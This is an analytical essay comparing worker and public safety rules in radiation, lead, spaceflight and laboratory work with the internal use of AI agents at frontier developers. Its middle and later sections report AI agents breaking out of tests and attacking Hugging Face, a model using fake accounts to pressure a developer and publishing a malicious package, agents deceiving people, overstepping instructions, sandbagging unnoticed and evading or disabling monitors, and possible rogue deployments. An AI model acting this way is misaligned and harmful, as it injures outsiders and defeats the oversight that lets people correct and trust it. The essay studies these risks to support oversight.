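The pregnant worker still has some choice. According to a 1998 DOE handbook, she declares her pregnancy voluntarily and in writing, and she may withdraw the declaration at any time. Until she declares it, the ordinary worker limit applies, and the ICRP considers the general system of protection adequate during that period. The handbook also recommends offering her other work in which she is unlikely to receive any further dose, by mutual agreement and without loss of pay or promotion.

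The mother's choices do affect the unborn child's protection, because the special limit applies only if she declares her pregnancy. A rule that forced her to disclose it would intrude on her privacy and might lead to her losing the job. But while the declaration stands, her employer can't offer her a bonus for exceeding the limit. Taking a radiation job does not count as agreeing to the higher dose on the child's behalf. The decision whether to declare is hers because she is the one who is pregnant, and an engineer has no comparable authority over strangers whose data an AI agent might steal.

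### What AI staff can agree to

Engineers at the leading AI companies are much better placed than the Appalachian miners. They are well paid, they understand the technology, and many could soon find another job. If consent justifies any extra risk at work, it should justify many of the risks that internal models pose to the engineers themselves, such as lost work, bad advice or disturbing output. A developer could reasonably let a tester switch off a filter for violent images if the tester knows what to expect and can decline without harming their career. DOE's recommendation of alternative work at the same pay for pregnant workers would be a good model for how to treat testers who decline.

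AI engineers' high salaries only indirectly support giving them weaker protection. Employers pay them well because their skills are scarce. If part of the salary were hazard pay, it would fall when the company made its internal models safer, and there is little reason to expect that. High pay does make their consent more credible, since someone with savings can more easily afford to quit.

An employee can also be an expert in AI and still lack the information needed to judge the risk of a particular model. Anthropic's staff who used Claude Opus 4.6 before August 2026 could not take into account the January break-in by an early version, because the company had not yet discovered it.

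Contractors may have less choice. A person paid by the hour to rate disturbing model outputs might depend on the next assignment and have no shares in the company. If that person works for an agency, information about risks also has to pass through it. At the Mound plant, the contractor withheld test results even from the government department it worked for. Developers therefore can't assume that a contractor agrees as freely as a senior engineer, even when both use the same model.

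If confidentiality terms stop current staff from discussing incidents, applicants can't find out how often agents misbehave or compare one developer with another. Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, since describing an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. But they can still tell their own users about the risks and let staff report problems to a regulator.

Whistleblower protection also matters because someone who can leave but can't safely complain has only a limited choice, and leaving doesn't help colleagues who stay or people outside the company. When a company uses a model in secret, its staff may be the only ones who could warn outsiders. A confidentiality agreement may be acceptable to the engineer who signs it but still deprive others of information they need to protect themselves.

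Staff can consent only to risks to themselves. No OpenAI employee could consent on behalf of Hugging Face. Similarly, space crews can accept the danger of a flight for themselves, but not for people on the ground.

AI staff would also suffer in a large enough catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they may have more to gain from taking risks than outsiders do. Suppose skipping a safety review would let a company finish a model sooner, but would add a 1-in-100,000 chance of death for each person in a country of 300 million. About 3,000 people would be expected to die. At $10 million per expected death, each person's added risk is worth $100. An employee whose shares rose by $10,000 might think the risk worth taking. Everyone else would bear the same risk without that gain, and paying them $100 each would cost about $30 billion.

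A company could in principle pay outsiders in advance if it knew who they were, as a factory might with a few neighbours. It can't do this when an agent may reach any computer on the internet. It can pay for damage afterwards, but only if someone traces it to the company, and the victims may not notice an intrusion. Compensation may cover the cost of rebuilding a server, but it doesn't make stolen data private again.

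### Can the public agree?

Defenders of looser internal rules can reasonably reply that nobody obtains the consent of every person they might harm. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, and a rule that required it would stop nearly all traffic. People accept such risks collectively, through the laws their representatives make, and they share in the benefits. On this view, the public has agreed to AI development just as it has agreed to cars or nuclear power.

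Radiation protection relies on something like this. The ICRP recommends against introducing a new source of radiation unless its benefit to the exposed people or to society outweighs the harm. It usually leaves that judgment to governments or national authorities, often after public consultation. They should look for an overall benefit to society, "and thus not necessarily to each individual". Some people may therefore have to live near a nuclear plant they oppose.

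But the approval comes with conditions. The ICRP also calls for restrictions on the dose or risk to individuals from each source, to prevent severely unfair results, and for a limit on each person's total dose from regulated sources. A government that approves a nuclear plant has not agreed to let people living nearby receive the dose allowed for workers. If the public's consent through law removed the need for special protection, there would be no reason for a separate public limit.

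Consent through law would cover internal AI use only if a legislature, or a regulator answerable to it, had considered that use specifically. Allowing companies to sell chatbots doesn't settle what they may do with an unreleased model, and the absence of a law may only mean that nobody has looked at the question. The decision-makers would need to know roughly what the models can do, which safeguards staff may remove, and what has already gone wrong.

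Their approval would also need to limit the harm that outsiders may face and allow those limits to change as models become more capable. Speed limits and driving tests protect pedestrians. Most people also both impose and bear some traffic risk, but very few run an unreleased AI model that could break into a developer's systems in return. National approval also falls short because an agent can harm people in countries that had no part in the decision.

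Third parties' protection should therefore depend on how much risk it is fair to impose on people who have not agreed to it, though this doesn't give each of them a veto. A developer can't determine how much risk is fair by asking what its own staff are willing to accept.

The argument from benefits depends on whether the public also gains from the weaker safeguard. People may gain from an AI model that helps to develop a medicine, including people who never use the model. But a general benefit from AI does not justify every risk taken in developing it, just as a factory that makes a useful drug may not dump its waste in a river to save money. The public plausibly gains from a weaker safeguard when testers use a helpful-only model on an isolated machine to find out whether the released version could help someone make a biological weapon. It is much harder to make that case for a coding agent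 that has broad access to the company's systems and runs unmonitored because monitoring would slow the engineers down.

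## Can training, vetting and monitoring justify weaker protection?

Unlike consent and pay, training, vetting and monitoring can make a hazard less dangerous. Where they do, looser rules for workers need much less moral justification. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm these measures prevent and who would otherwise have suffered it.

### Training and badges in radiation work

American employers must train workers who may receive more than 1 mSv in a year, which is the public's dose limit, and measure the individual doses of those who may receive more than 5 mSv, a tenth of the workers' limit. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pending proposal would reinforce both duties. In an older answer, the Commission's staff said that anyone who receives an occupational dose, however small, should have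 training, and that the amount of instruction should match the hazard.

A worker usually wears a badge that measures radiation, and the employer adds up the readings over the year. Suppose they reach 45 mSv by September. The worker can legally receive only 5 mSv more before January, so the employer has to assign other work or reduce the exposure. According to McDermott, the proposal would also require stricter protection as doses approach the limit.

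A radiation badge lets an employer enforce a dose limit and find the jobs that give the highest doses, but it doesn't make the radiation less harmful. On the linear assumption, a worker with a recorded dose of 20 mSv has the same added risk of cancer as someone who received 20 mSv without knowing it. The badge is good reason to trust that workers will stay below 50 mSv, but it doesn't justify setting their limit at 50 mSv rather than 1.

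### Blood tests for lead

American rules on lead set out what employers must do when a worker's blood lead is high. Employers must test workers' blood because lead poisoning can go almost unnoticed at first, though over time it can damage the brain, nerves, kidneys and reproductive organs. In general industry, which covers most workplaces other than building sites, a worker whose result is 40 micrograms per decilitre or more must be tested every two months until two results in a row are below 40. If a result is 60 or more, the employer must arrange a second test within two weeks and, if that confirms the result, take the worker off lead work. The employer must also take the worker off lead work if recent results, usually the last three, average 50 or more, unless the latest is below 40.

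A worker with results of 54, 49 and 51 would have to stop because the results average 51, even though none reached 60. A worker with results of 58, 57 and 38 has the same average but could carry on because the latest result is below 40.

The employer must maintain the removed worker's pay and benefits for up to 18 months. If a bad result meant losing wages, workers would have a reason to avoid the test. Having to pay removed workers also gives the employer a reason to keep exposure down. The worker can return after two results below 40, at least a week apart.

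On building sites, employers must take a worker off lead work once the worker's blood lead reaches 50 micrograms per decilitre. According to J. J. Keller's copy of OSHA's guidance, that worker must then stay out of any work where airborne lead averages 30 micrograms per cubic metre or more over a shift, although other workers may legally be exposed to an average of up to 50.

| Rule | Removal from lead work | Return |
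|---|---|---|
| Federal, general industry | 60, or an average of 50 | Below 40 |
| Federal, construction | 50 | Below 40 |
| Michigan, both | 30, or repeated results above 20 | Below 15 |

Michigan adopted its stricter levels in 2018, and in 2022 Michigan State University described it as the only state with a lower permitted level than the federal one. A worker with a blood lead level of 35 could return to lead work under the federal rule, but a Michigan employer would have to remove that worker. OSHA acknowledged in 2022 that adults can suffer harm below the federal removal levels, and even below the level at which they may return to work. It asked for comments on lowering these levels. A revision by the California Department of Industrial Relations lowers the level at which construction employers must offer yearly medical examinations from 40 to 20.

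Even a good blood test protects only the person who takes it. Workers can carry lead dust home on their clothes to their children, whom the employer does not test.

The system depends on several conditions. A laboratory can measure the lead in a worker's blood, and lead usually builds up slowly enough for a test every two months to catch it. Officials can name a level at which exposure should stop, even if they disagree about the number. The employer has the power and the duty to stop the exposure, and keeps records that an inspector can check. Radiation work meets most of these conditions, but internal AI use doesn't meet several.

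### Training and vetting staff

Training and vetting are most clearly useful against mistakes and misuse by people. A trained engineer is less likely to give an agent a password it doesn't need, and more likely to report odd behaviour instead of restarting the agent. Vetting can keep a dangerous model away from people with obvious reasons to misuse it. A developer also knows who its staff are and can dismiss them, whereas a customer may be anonymous. These are good reasons to let a small group of testers use a model that answers dangerous questions.

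Training, vetting and monitoring become weaker reasons to relax protection as the group of internal users grows. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) recommends that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models, how senior those employees are, whether access is tiered and which uses the company prohibits. Without such details, an outsider can't tell whether "vetted staff" means ten biosecurity specialists or every employee. Vetting also does little to prevent misuse by the people who control it, such as a company's leaders.

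Anthropic already sells access with fewer safeguards to customers it can vet. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. A security firm may need to see how an attack works to stop it, and the application lets Anthropic check who is asking.

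Under the arrangement, looser safeguards depend on a verified identity and a specific need, so a hospital laboratory that studies viruses may have a better claim to Mythos 5.2 than an accountant at Anthropic.

Vetting users also doesn't change how the model behaves. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is about as trustworthy a user as an AI company could find. Background checks on the institute's staff wouldn't have prevented this.

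### Monitoring the agent

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to an employee's badge is a monitor, usually another AI model, that checks what the agent writes and does and flags anything suspicious. The monitor's value depends on how much of the agent's activity it covers and how often it is right.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), brings together much of the evidence on both. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal agent traffic. But its monitors did not run on some of the riskiest activity, the cybersecurity tests in which agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

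A small share of traffic can also include many agents. In a million agent sessions, 0.1 percent is 1,000, more than the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. The records also have gaps. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10 percent of the agents' activity.

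Where monitors do run, they miss some harmful behaviour. Anthropic tested the monitors it uses during training on known ways for a model to cheat for a higher reward, and they reliably caught about 90 percent. It then let a model read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite the caught cheats, and about 40 percent fell below the level that counts as serious. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, because a real agent would not normally see the monitor's reasoning. But a radiation badge doesn't have this problem, because gamma rays don't change in response to it.

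A monitor with a good catch rate can still give its human reviewers too much to read. Suppose that 100 of a million agent sessions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 80 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones:

harmful sessions caught: 100 × 0.80 = 80

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = about 10,000

Reviewers would have to go through more than 10,000 flags to find 80 harmful sessions, and would never see the other 20 that the monitor missed. The company could make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more harmful sessions.

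Monitors do better when they can read an agent's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite METR research in which this raised the average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent. The advantage may not last. OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this.

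Training can also make a model's reasoning unreliable as evidence of how it will act. Because of a technical error, Anthropic based part of a model's reward on its private reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does. OSHA's lead standard addresses a similar problem by barring employers from routinely giving workers drugs that remove lead from the body, because the drugs could improve blood test results while the exposure continued.

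METR (2026) raised this concern in June after evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. As developers train their models further, they need to make sure that the models aren't simply getting better at evading monitors. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### What METR found inside the companies

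METR obtained such access in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's agents. The researcher found previously unknown weaknesses and, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Agents at the time had to do that kind of planning in writing, where a monitor could read it, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for models to evade the monitors as the researcher had. This conclusion depends on models still needing to write out their plans.

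METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, read the model's full reasoning, and see confidential information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

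METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

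This evidence is moderately reassuring about February and March. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Sudden harm without a known limit

Testing workers' blood for lead every two months is suitable because levels seldom go from safe to dangerous overnight, but an AI agent can do serious damage in an afternoon. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, so a monitor that alerted staff the next morning would have helped with the clean-up but not prevented the harm. Charnock and colleagues note that developers often monitor after the fact, when the harmful action may already be complete.

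A radiation badge registers exposure only after it has happened, but a company can hold an AI agent's action until a monitor has checked it. A short delay before actions such as publishing code or copying a model's weights could prevent irreversible harm. Checking every action this way would be expensive, so developers commonly run cheap monitors on most activity and keep the strongest for what they consider high-risk. The protection therefore depends on whether they sort the activity correctly.

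Delayed review can also matter when an agent never leaves the company's systems. If a monitor flags cheating during training and nobody reads the flag until the run is over, training may already have reinforced the cheating. Models trained on the resulting data could learn to cheat too.

AI agents have no threshold comparable to the 60 used for lead. A company could count deceptive acts per thousand tasks, but the acts differ too much in severity for the total to mean much. A thousand small lies about whether a program passed its tests may do less harm than one stolen copy of a model. A company also cannot allow an agent a set number of minor break-ins each year, the way a radiation worker is allowed a yearly dose.

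A worker is better off with a removal level for lead than without one, even though Michigan and the federal government set very different levels and OSHA thinks its own may be too high. Developers could likewise choose events that always stop an agent, such as an attempt to switch off a monitor, even without proof that these are the right ones. Such a rule is cruder than a dose limit, but staff would not have to debate each time whether the behaviour was serious.

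### The power to stop an agent

Under the lead standard, a worker stops doing work that exposes them to lead once their test results meet the criteria. At an AI company, a flag has to reach somebody who understands it and has the authority to act. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages between agents, but managers missed their significance.

A flag may also never reach a reviewer. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively tested the later stages of its monitoring, in which software summarises the flags and people review them. It also sometimes changes its filters without checking whether they now discard more real cases.

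The rule on lead workers' pay suggests another weakness in monitoring. An engineer whose project stops whenever a monitor flags an agent has a reason to run the agent where it isn't monitored, much as a worker facing lost wages has a reason to skip a blood test. A company could reduce that temptation by extending the deadline when it halts an agent and not counting the delay against the team.

Protecting the company from its own incentives is harder. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face had delayed its own research and cost it a great deal. An employer under the lead standard also pays when it removes a worker, but the removal is mandatory, and an inspector can find out if it doesn't happen. If a developer alone sets the rules, reviews the flags and stands to lose by stopping, outsiders have little reason to assume it will stop in time.

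### Letting outsiders inspect

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually by working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. METR's three-week review at Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems, and the investigation at OpenAI was the second.

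Most outside testing of AI has involved sending questions to a model over the internet. This can show what the model can do, but not which agents the company monitors or whether anyone reads the flags. A copy of the internal systems might help, but evaluators would have to trust that it matched the original, which changes constantly. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because evaluators can use company computers in a locked room instead of credentials that an attacker might steal.

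Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and whether the models are aligned. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. The assessments should be continuous, because a finding about monitoring can go out of date within weeks. If that isn't yet possible, a developer could accept periodic assessments, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

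They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings it simply disliked, and evaluators should tell readers when a removal affects the conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. If other safeguards failed, evaluators should eventually be able to take the most serious concerns to a government. These measures would let evaluators report concerns but would not give them the power to stop a model.

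### The companies' commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators employee-level access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners soon signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to make such reviews credible. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They say a developer should not own an evaluator or have other significant business with it. They also want each developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree.

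On 18 September, the day of the letter, Anthropic announced its first partner, the large consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Its knowledge of how these clients use AI could be valuable, but it also has an interest in the industry's success that a university or charity might not share.

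In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose this arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions.

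METR's next report on Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, showed the weakness of this bargain. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing such details could itself increase the risk. But METR also wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't choose between them without seeing it.

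OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month review of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

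OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which assessors can use some of the resources available to the company's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each review needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

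The restrictions cover what staff tell Apollo Research in conversation. When an engineer says that a team routinely ignores alarms, for example, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This guards against publishing gossip as fact, but it may also keep out warnings that staff give only in conversation.

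### Costs and objections

Developers have some good reasons for caution. Evaluators inside a company will overhear things unrelated to their review, and a rival might later hire them. Banking regulators have faced a similar problem, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before AI evaluators may join a developer's competitors. With strict enough terms, the evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

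A written finding can also become evidence in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report it had commissioned from a security consultant. A developer that invites evaluators may therefore create evidence against itself that a more careless competitor avoids by refusing them. This is a strong argument for making embedded assessments compulsory for all leading developers, but a weaker argument against having them.

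The reviews also take up staff time, and few organisations are qualified to do them. Evaluators who spend months inside one company have less time to test other companies' models. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh these drawbacks. The two reviews they could draw on give that view some support, since both produced findings that the public would probably not otherwise have had. But both were short and covered little of the companies' work.

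A more serious problem is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR let participants in its May report withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. An employer, by contrast, can't withdraw from a lead inspection because it dislikes how the inspection is going. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships influenced how hard it resisted redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these compromises.

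Access alone may also change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the reviews "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For example, a developer that wants its coding agents to work with fewer restrictions could claim that its monitors would catch an agent trying to copy model weights before the copy left the company. If evaluators disproved that claim, the developer would lose its reason for loosening the restrictions.

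## How do other hazardous technologies separate participants from bystanders?

A rocket can fall on a town, and a modified virus can spread far from the laboratory that made it. American launch rules and European laboratory rules therefore require an operator to show, before starting, that people outside the operation will be adequately protected. Participants may face more danger. A launch company relies mainly on a risk calculation, while a laboratory relies on barriers.

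### Passengers fly on consent

In the United States, people can fly on a commercial spacecraft that the government has not certified as safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, but Congress has barred it from making most rules to protect the people on board. In 2004, Congress imposed the ban for eight years so that a young industry could develop with less regulation. It has extended this "learning period" several times, most recently until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The FAA cannot propose such rules until that date, so binding ones would come later.

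Until then, passengers rely mainly on informed consent. eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006) lists what a company must tell passengers in writing before it takes their money or agrees to fly them. The company must describe every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, and warn that there are also unknown hazards. It must disclose how many people have flown in space, how many of them have died or been seriously injured, and the accident record of its vehicle. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions in person. They then sign a consent form that names the vehicle and states that they are on board voluntarily.

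Companies must tell passengers much more than Viscusi found employers telling their workers in 1983. Before hiring crew members, a company must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, but the rules do not require it to give them the list of hazards that passengers receive or to get their signed consent.

Some federal rules do protect the people on board. The cabin must have breathable air, a backup oxygen supply and a way to detect and put out a fire, and the company must test the vehicle in flight before carrying passengers. But much of the crew's training is meant to protect people on the ground. Crew members must learn their roles "so that the vehicle will not harm the public", and pilots must practise directing the vehicle away from populated areas in case the crew has to abandon it.

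The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that, as of May 2025, no commercial human spaceflight had killed a passenger, a government astronaut or a member of the public. A test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member and injured another in 2014. Too few people have flown for this record to show that the flights are safe.

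### Numerical limits protect the public

eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* sets two kinds of limit on the risk each launch poses to people who are not on board. The collective limit caps the expected number of deaths and serious injuries across a group, and the individual limit caps the risk to any one person.

| Group | Expected casualties per launch | Chance of casualty for any one person |
|---|---|---|
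| Public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Staff of neighbouring operations | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crew and passengers | No limit | No limit |

Under a separate limit for aircraft, the company must keep them out of any area where their chance of being hit by dangerous debris would exceed 1 in 1,000,000.

Both the individual and the collective limit are necessary. With only an individual limit, a company could fly over a city of a million people and expose each of them to a 1-in-1,000,000 risk, or one expected casualty per launch. The individual limit is still needed because a company could otherwise concentrate the whole permitted collective risk on one farmhouse.

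The Federal Register's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019) defines the middle group as members of the public who are on the launch site or an adjacent one. This could include another company's technicians at the next launch pad. They have not agreed to fly, yet each may bear ten times as much risk as someone outside the site, probably because a stricter limit could force everyone else on the site to stop work whenever one company launched. They are much like the secretaries at a nuclear plant, whose employer can move them to the higher dose limit because of where they work.

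The limits apply to each launch, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. The United States accounted for 217 commercial launches in 2025, and the government is aiming for 10,000 licensed launches a year by 2035, according to *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026). If every launch only just met the collective limit, 217 launches a year would cause one casualty about every 46 years on average, and 10,000 would cause one a year. Similarly, a person living near a site with 100 launches a year could face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the highest risk to the public that Britain treats as tolerable, although the British figure counts only deaths.

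### How a company shows that a launch is safe enough

For each way a rocket could fail, the company multiplies the chance of the failure by the casualties it would cause on average. It then adds up the results:

expected casualties = sum over all failures of (probability of the failure × casualties if it happens)

Suppose a rocket has a 2 percent chance of breaking up over land, and the debris would then cause 0.005 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties is 0.0001, exactly the limit for the public. If the chance of a break-up were 4 percent, the company would have to halve the average casualties from a break-up to stay within the limit, perhaps by choosing a different route.

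To get these numbers, the company models the planned flight and the ways the rocket could stray from it. It works out how the rocket would break up, where the wind would carry the pieces, how many people would be there and how well buildings would shelter them. It estimates the chance of failure from flight history. For a rocket that has flown at least twice, it uses that rocket's own record, including anomalies that did not end in an accident. For a newer one, it must use the results of earlier rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances.

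The company's method must give results at least as cautious as those from past accidents, tests or other valid benchmarks. After each flight, the company compares the data with its assumptions and must resolve any inconsistency before the rocket flies again.

The FAA also considers how bad a failure would be, however unlikely it is. If any foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average in areas the company does not control, the company must be able to abort the flight or convince the FAA that the rocket is reliable enough. In the example, a failure would cause 0.005 casualties on average, so the rocket would probably need an abort system. The system must end the flight if the rocket crosses preset limits, and the calculations must allow for the system failing. If a failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, the abort system must meet a stricter standard.

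A company launching a small rocket can sometimes avoid most of this through physical containment. It shows that the rocket does not have enough energy to endanger anyone outside a certain area, and then keeps the public out of that area. How often the rocket fails hardly matters, because a failure cannot harm the public.

The FAA is loosening parts of this system. In October 2026 it dropped a rolling limit on the risk that debris poses to aircraft (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes further changes, open for comment until 9 December. One would let a company switch off its abort capability for one phase of a flight and switch it on again later. Another would have the company average the harm from aborted flights and from flights that stray off course, which some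 applicants had calculated separately. The FAA calls this a clarification, but the average can hide a bad result for one of the two types of flight.

Novelly also reports a proposal to limit a required assessment of harm from debris to the general public, leaving out launch companies' own staff. This would separate participants from the public more sharply. The Transportation Department, which oversees the FAA, says it is not compromising on safety. It announces a larger overhaul for 2027 in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.

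### Laboratories must have containment first

The European Union has separate laws for using genetically modified micro-organisms behind barriers and for releasing modified organisms into the environment. *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers "contained use", in which a laboratory or factory takes specific measures to limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment. The directive applies to bacteria, viruses and cells in culture. Ireland has extended its own rules to modified plants and animals, according to the Irish EPA's *Contained use of GMOs*.

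Before starting, the laboratory must assess what harm the organism could do, how severe it would be and how likely it is. The assessment puts the work into one of four classes, each with a matching level of containment:

| Class | Risk | Before work begins | Examples of containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority when the premises are first used | Protective clothing, easily cleaned benches |
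| 2 | Low | Notify the authority of the work | Restricted access, treatment of waste to make organisms inactive |
| 3 | Moderate | Obtain written consent | Isolated laboratory, filtered exhaust air |
| 4 | High | Obtain written consent | Airlock, showers, complete change of clothing, filtered air in both directions |

A laboratory new to class 2 work must usually wait 45 days after notifying the authority, which can object in that time. A laboratory that has already met the requirements for class 2 work can begin as soon as it notifies the authority. For classes 3 and 4, the authority has up to 90 days to decide, or 45 if it has already approved the premises for work of that class.

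If it is unclear which class applies, the laboratory must use the stricter measures until it has enough evidence for looser ones and the authority agrees. Most contained work in 2009–2014 was in class 1 or 2, according to a European Commission report summarised by Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

A separate EU law on worker safety sorts natural pathogens into four groups by their likely effect on a healthy adult. A laboratory can start from these groups but must also consider animals, plants and the wider environment. A modified virus that is harmless to staff could still need strict containment if it kills cattle.

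People near a laboratory have a right to some information. If they could be seriously endangered if containment failed, an emergency plan must exist before work begins, and the authorities must publish information about the plan. A laboratory can ask to keep trade secrets confidential, but not its location, the class of work, the containment measures or the foreseeable harmful effects.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) covers the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, meaning their intentional introduction into the environment without specific containment measures. Every release needs an environmental risk assessment and consent from the competent authority, which should agree only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe. Products for sale also need labels, tracing and monitoring after they reach the market.

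These later duties don't apply to contained work because the organism is not supposed to leave containment. For class 1 work, the laboratory doesn't need permission for each new use, but it still has to assess the risk every time, keep a record and show it to the authority on request.

The directive follows a "step by step" principle between the laboratory and the market. Researchers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, but only if earlier results show that the next step is safe enough. A field trial therefore needs consent even if nobody plans to sell the organism.

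These rules may also become looser. The European Parliament's *Placing on the market of genetically modified micro-organisms* describes a proposal to amend the release directive for micro-organisms. According to Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026), Parliament voted in November 2026 to weaken the rules. Save Our Seeds campaigns against the change, which the EU's member governments must also approve.

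### What the two systems have in common

Both systems set strict rules for outsiders' safety and looser rules for participants' safety, and the operator must show that outsiders are protected before work begins.

The pattern is clearest in spaceflight, where there is no numerical limit on passengers' risk. Laboratory staff have much more protection than passengers. The EU requires staff and environmental exposure to be kept to the lowest reasonably practicable level, and many containment measures, such as gloves and controls on airborne droplets, protect the staff first. Staff face more risk than the neighbours mainly because they work inside the containment barrier.

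### Launch calculations don't transfer well to AI

No accepted method gives a probability that an AI agent will misbehave. Developers can count incidents, but the result depends heavily on what they count. Anthropic's review found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs, while Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of simulated runs of one exercise. Neither figure helps much in estimating how often an agent would sabotage the code it writes for a training run.

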